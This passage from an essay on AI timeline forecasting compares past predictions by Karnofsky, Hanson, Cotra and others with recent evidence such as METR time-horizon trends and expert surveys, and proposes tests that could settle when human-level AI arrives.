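Karnofsky's published estimates put transformative AI later than hers did. His 2021 figures, which included an even chance by 2060, were close to what he had believed for years, but he began to plan more seriously for an early arrival. In 2022 he wrote *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, about a hypothetical company that thinks it can build such a system within a year. He left Open Philanthropy in 2024. That October its staff wrote that recent advances had led many experts to expect transformative AI sooner.

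The 2023 survey somewhat supports Cotra's emphasis on computing. Respondents estimated how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade with half as much of each input. On their estimates, halving the fall in the price of computing would have slowed progress most, and halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. The differences were modest, though, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that the organisers suspected some had misread the question.

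### What language models were evidence for

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had much the same design as GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2 model. Given a few examples in its prompt, it could attempt translation, arithmetic or trivia without further training. Its successors kept improving with more data, more computing power and further training on people's ratings of their outputs.

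This supports Karnofsky's suggestion that a few more general breakthroughs might be enough, and counts against Hanson's view that AI needs many separate tools. Hanson had said that a long record of systems growing more capable without growing more complex would weaken his case, and six years of language models are a fair start on that record. His strongest remaining reply is that AI still needs parts nobody has found yet, and many researchers agree that something is missing.

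Robin Hanson forecast in December 2016 that the AI boom would bust. That looks wrong so far, though he gave no date. He also made the more careful claim that deep learning could not remake the world economy in two decades, and ten years of that period remain.

The record partly supports both Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether progress comes in jumps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes sharp jumps in particular abilities even while overall performance improves steadily. For example, models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Forecasters who track a broad average will see fairly smooth progress, but a single dangerous skill may improve sharply without useful warning. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these jumps are.

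### Where AI stands in October 2026

The most widely used trend comes from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley. METR estimates how long tasks take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is about six doublings in 29 months, or one every five months. If the same pace continued, models would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours) in about 2029.

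There are good reasons not to rely on that date. Most of METR's tasks are software tasks with a clear test of success, which a year of ordinary work lacks. A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks can't measure reliably beyond 16 hours. METR had also corrected its method in March, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to a fifth.

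Scott Alexander used METR's graph for his forecast in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. He defined AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thought AI was already clever enough in one sense, since it could answer hard physics questions, but that it got confused, invented facts and lacked a sense of its situation. He thought a shortage of computing power around 2028 might slow progress. He also thought AI research done by AI might speed it up, but called this one of the biggest blanks in his model.

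The automation of AI research is now central to the argument. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They noted that AI had not yet been able to improve itself recursively, but 20 of the interviewees named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Taylor would no doubt have pointed to their different incentives, but company researchers have also seen systems that outsiders have not.

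From 2014 to 2019, the intelligence explosion was mostly a subject for Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their critics. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic have since co-written *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Christiano has become more alarmed too. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This is a judgement about danger, not a dated forecast, but it would make little sense if he thought powerful AI was decades away.

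Researchers no longer agree even on whether AGI is still in the future. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an online poll of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training.

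| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AGI already exists | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| It can't be built | 3.9% |

More than half (52.4%) also said that AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough. About a quarter thought AI could already improve itself with little human help, while 35% thought this was between three and 25 years away. The sample is small and not random, so the percentages are rough, but sampling alone can't explain such wide disagreement.

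It is also close to Yudkowsky's prediction that experts would at no point agree that AGI was near. Some now think AGI has already arrived, while others think a discovery is still missing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September that the company's new model, Astra, might open the era of AGI, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, but no general agreement followed. Yudkowsky was less accurate in expecting the field to stay calm until the end. Many researchers have become worried without agreeing on a date, which is closer to what Grace described.

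Forecasts made with more care still differ just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts called LEAP. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the panel's median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by the same year, and another quarter gave only 30%.

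*Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert on the panel expects that by 2030, 23% of panellists will say the state of AI most resembles a scenario of rapid progress. The institute first described this figure as the probability of that scenario, and corrected the description after a critic objected. An expert who is certain that progress will not be rapid could still answer 23%, if they expect that share of their colleagues to disagree.

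### Too late, or still open

On one reading, the estimates of 2014 to 2019 were too late. Since the 2016 survey, researchers' median date for HLMI has moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. Cotra moved hers ten years earlier within two years of her report. Machines reached several language and mathematics milestones ahead of the forecasts, one by about 25 years. Forecasters who use all the evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, but the researchers' two latest revisions were large and in the same direction.

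On the other reading, events so far are consistent with the older forecasts. Full human-level AI has not arrived, though the dates by which forecasters gave it a 10% chance have passed. The wide ranges some people gave have not yet ended. Robotics has progressed more slowly than forecast.

A survey's median can be too late even if the actual date falls within the range around it. One way to see how much this matters is to suppose that HLMI arrives in a given year and look up each survey's probability that it would arrive by then. These figures are approximate because they come from joining the stated points with straight lines.

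| Survey and milestone | By 2030 | By 2034 | By 2042 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, most professions | 28% | 37% | 52% |
| 2016, every task | 16% | 20% | 29% |
| 2016, every occupation | 7% | 9% | 12% |
| 2023, every task | 16% | 24% | 40% |

If HLMI arrived in 2034, that would not refute the 2016 respondents' forecast, which gave it a one-in-five chance of arriving by then. Müller and Bostrom's respondents would look fairly accurate, partly because they answered an easier question and partly because the enthusiasts among them may have been right. Only the forecast for automating every occupation and Hanson's estimate of a century would look badly wrong.

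The 2023 row is surprising because its median is 14 years earlier than the 2016 median, yet both rows give about a 16% chance by 2030. Researchers moved probability from the second half of the century to the 2030s and 2040s. So someone who had based a decision on the chance of early AI, as Karnofsky did, had less to revise than someone who had planned around the median.

The case that the median estimates were too late therefore rests mostly on the forecasters' own changes of mind and on progress in tasks that a computer can do entirely with text. Both are evidence, but the case is weaker because the same people also expected robots to fold laundry by 2022, which was too early.

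### What would settle it

Some of the disagreement would disappear if people agreed on a test. Muehlhauser's 2015 definition of HLMI, which is based on a list of occupations, could supply one. If independent judges tested AI systems each year on even the knowledge-work part of that list, people could check the claim that AGI already exists. If a system scored brilliantly on examinations but could do only 40% of the jobs, that would show that examination scores had misled people. A system that could do 90% would meet Alexander's definition, and people who still expect a century would have to explain why the remaining jobs should take so long.

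Hanson's preferred measure, the share of jobs that machines do more cheaply, will respond more slowly. Alexander gave only a 50% chance that AI would do half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. If the employment figures look ordinary in 2034, the reason could be that AI is weak or that firms are slow to adopt it, and someone would need to test the systems directly to find out which.

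The idea of an intelligence explosion can be tested by checking whether AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. If AI took over half the work of a laboratory and each new model still needed as much time and computing as before, that would suggest that computing, not labour, is the constraint, and would favour later dates. If the time between equal improvements kept shrinking while the supply of chips grew at its old rate, the early forecasts would become much more plausible.

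The survey's organisers could also resurvey the 49 people whom the 2019 team matched to their 2016 answers, which are now ten years old. If outside judges scored those people's answers on the 32 milestones, the organisers could see whether those who were right about essays and laundry now give different dates for HLMI from those who were wrong.
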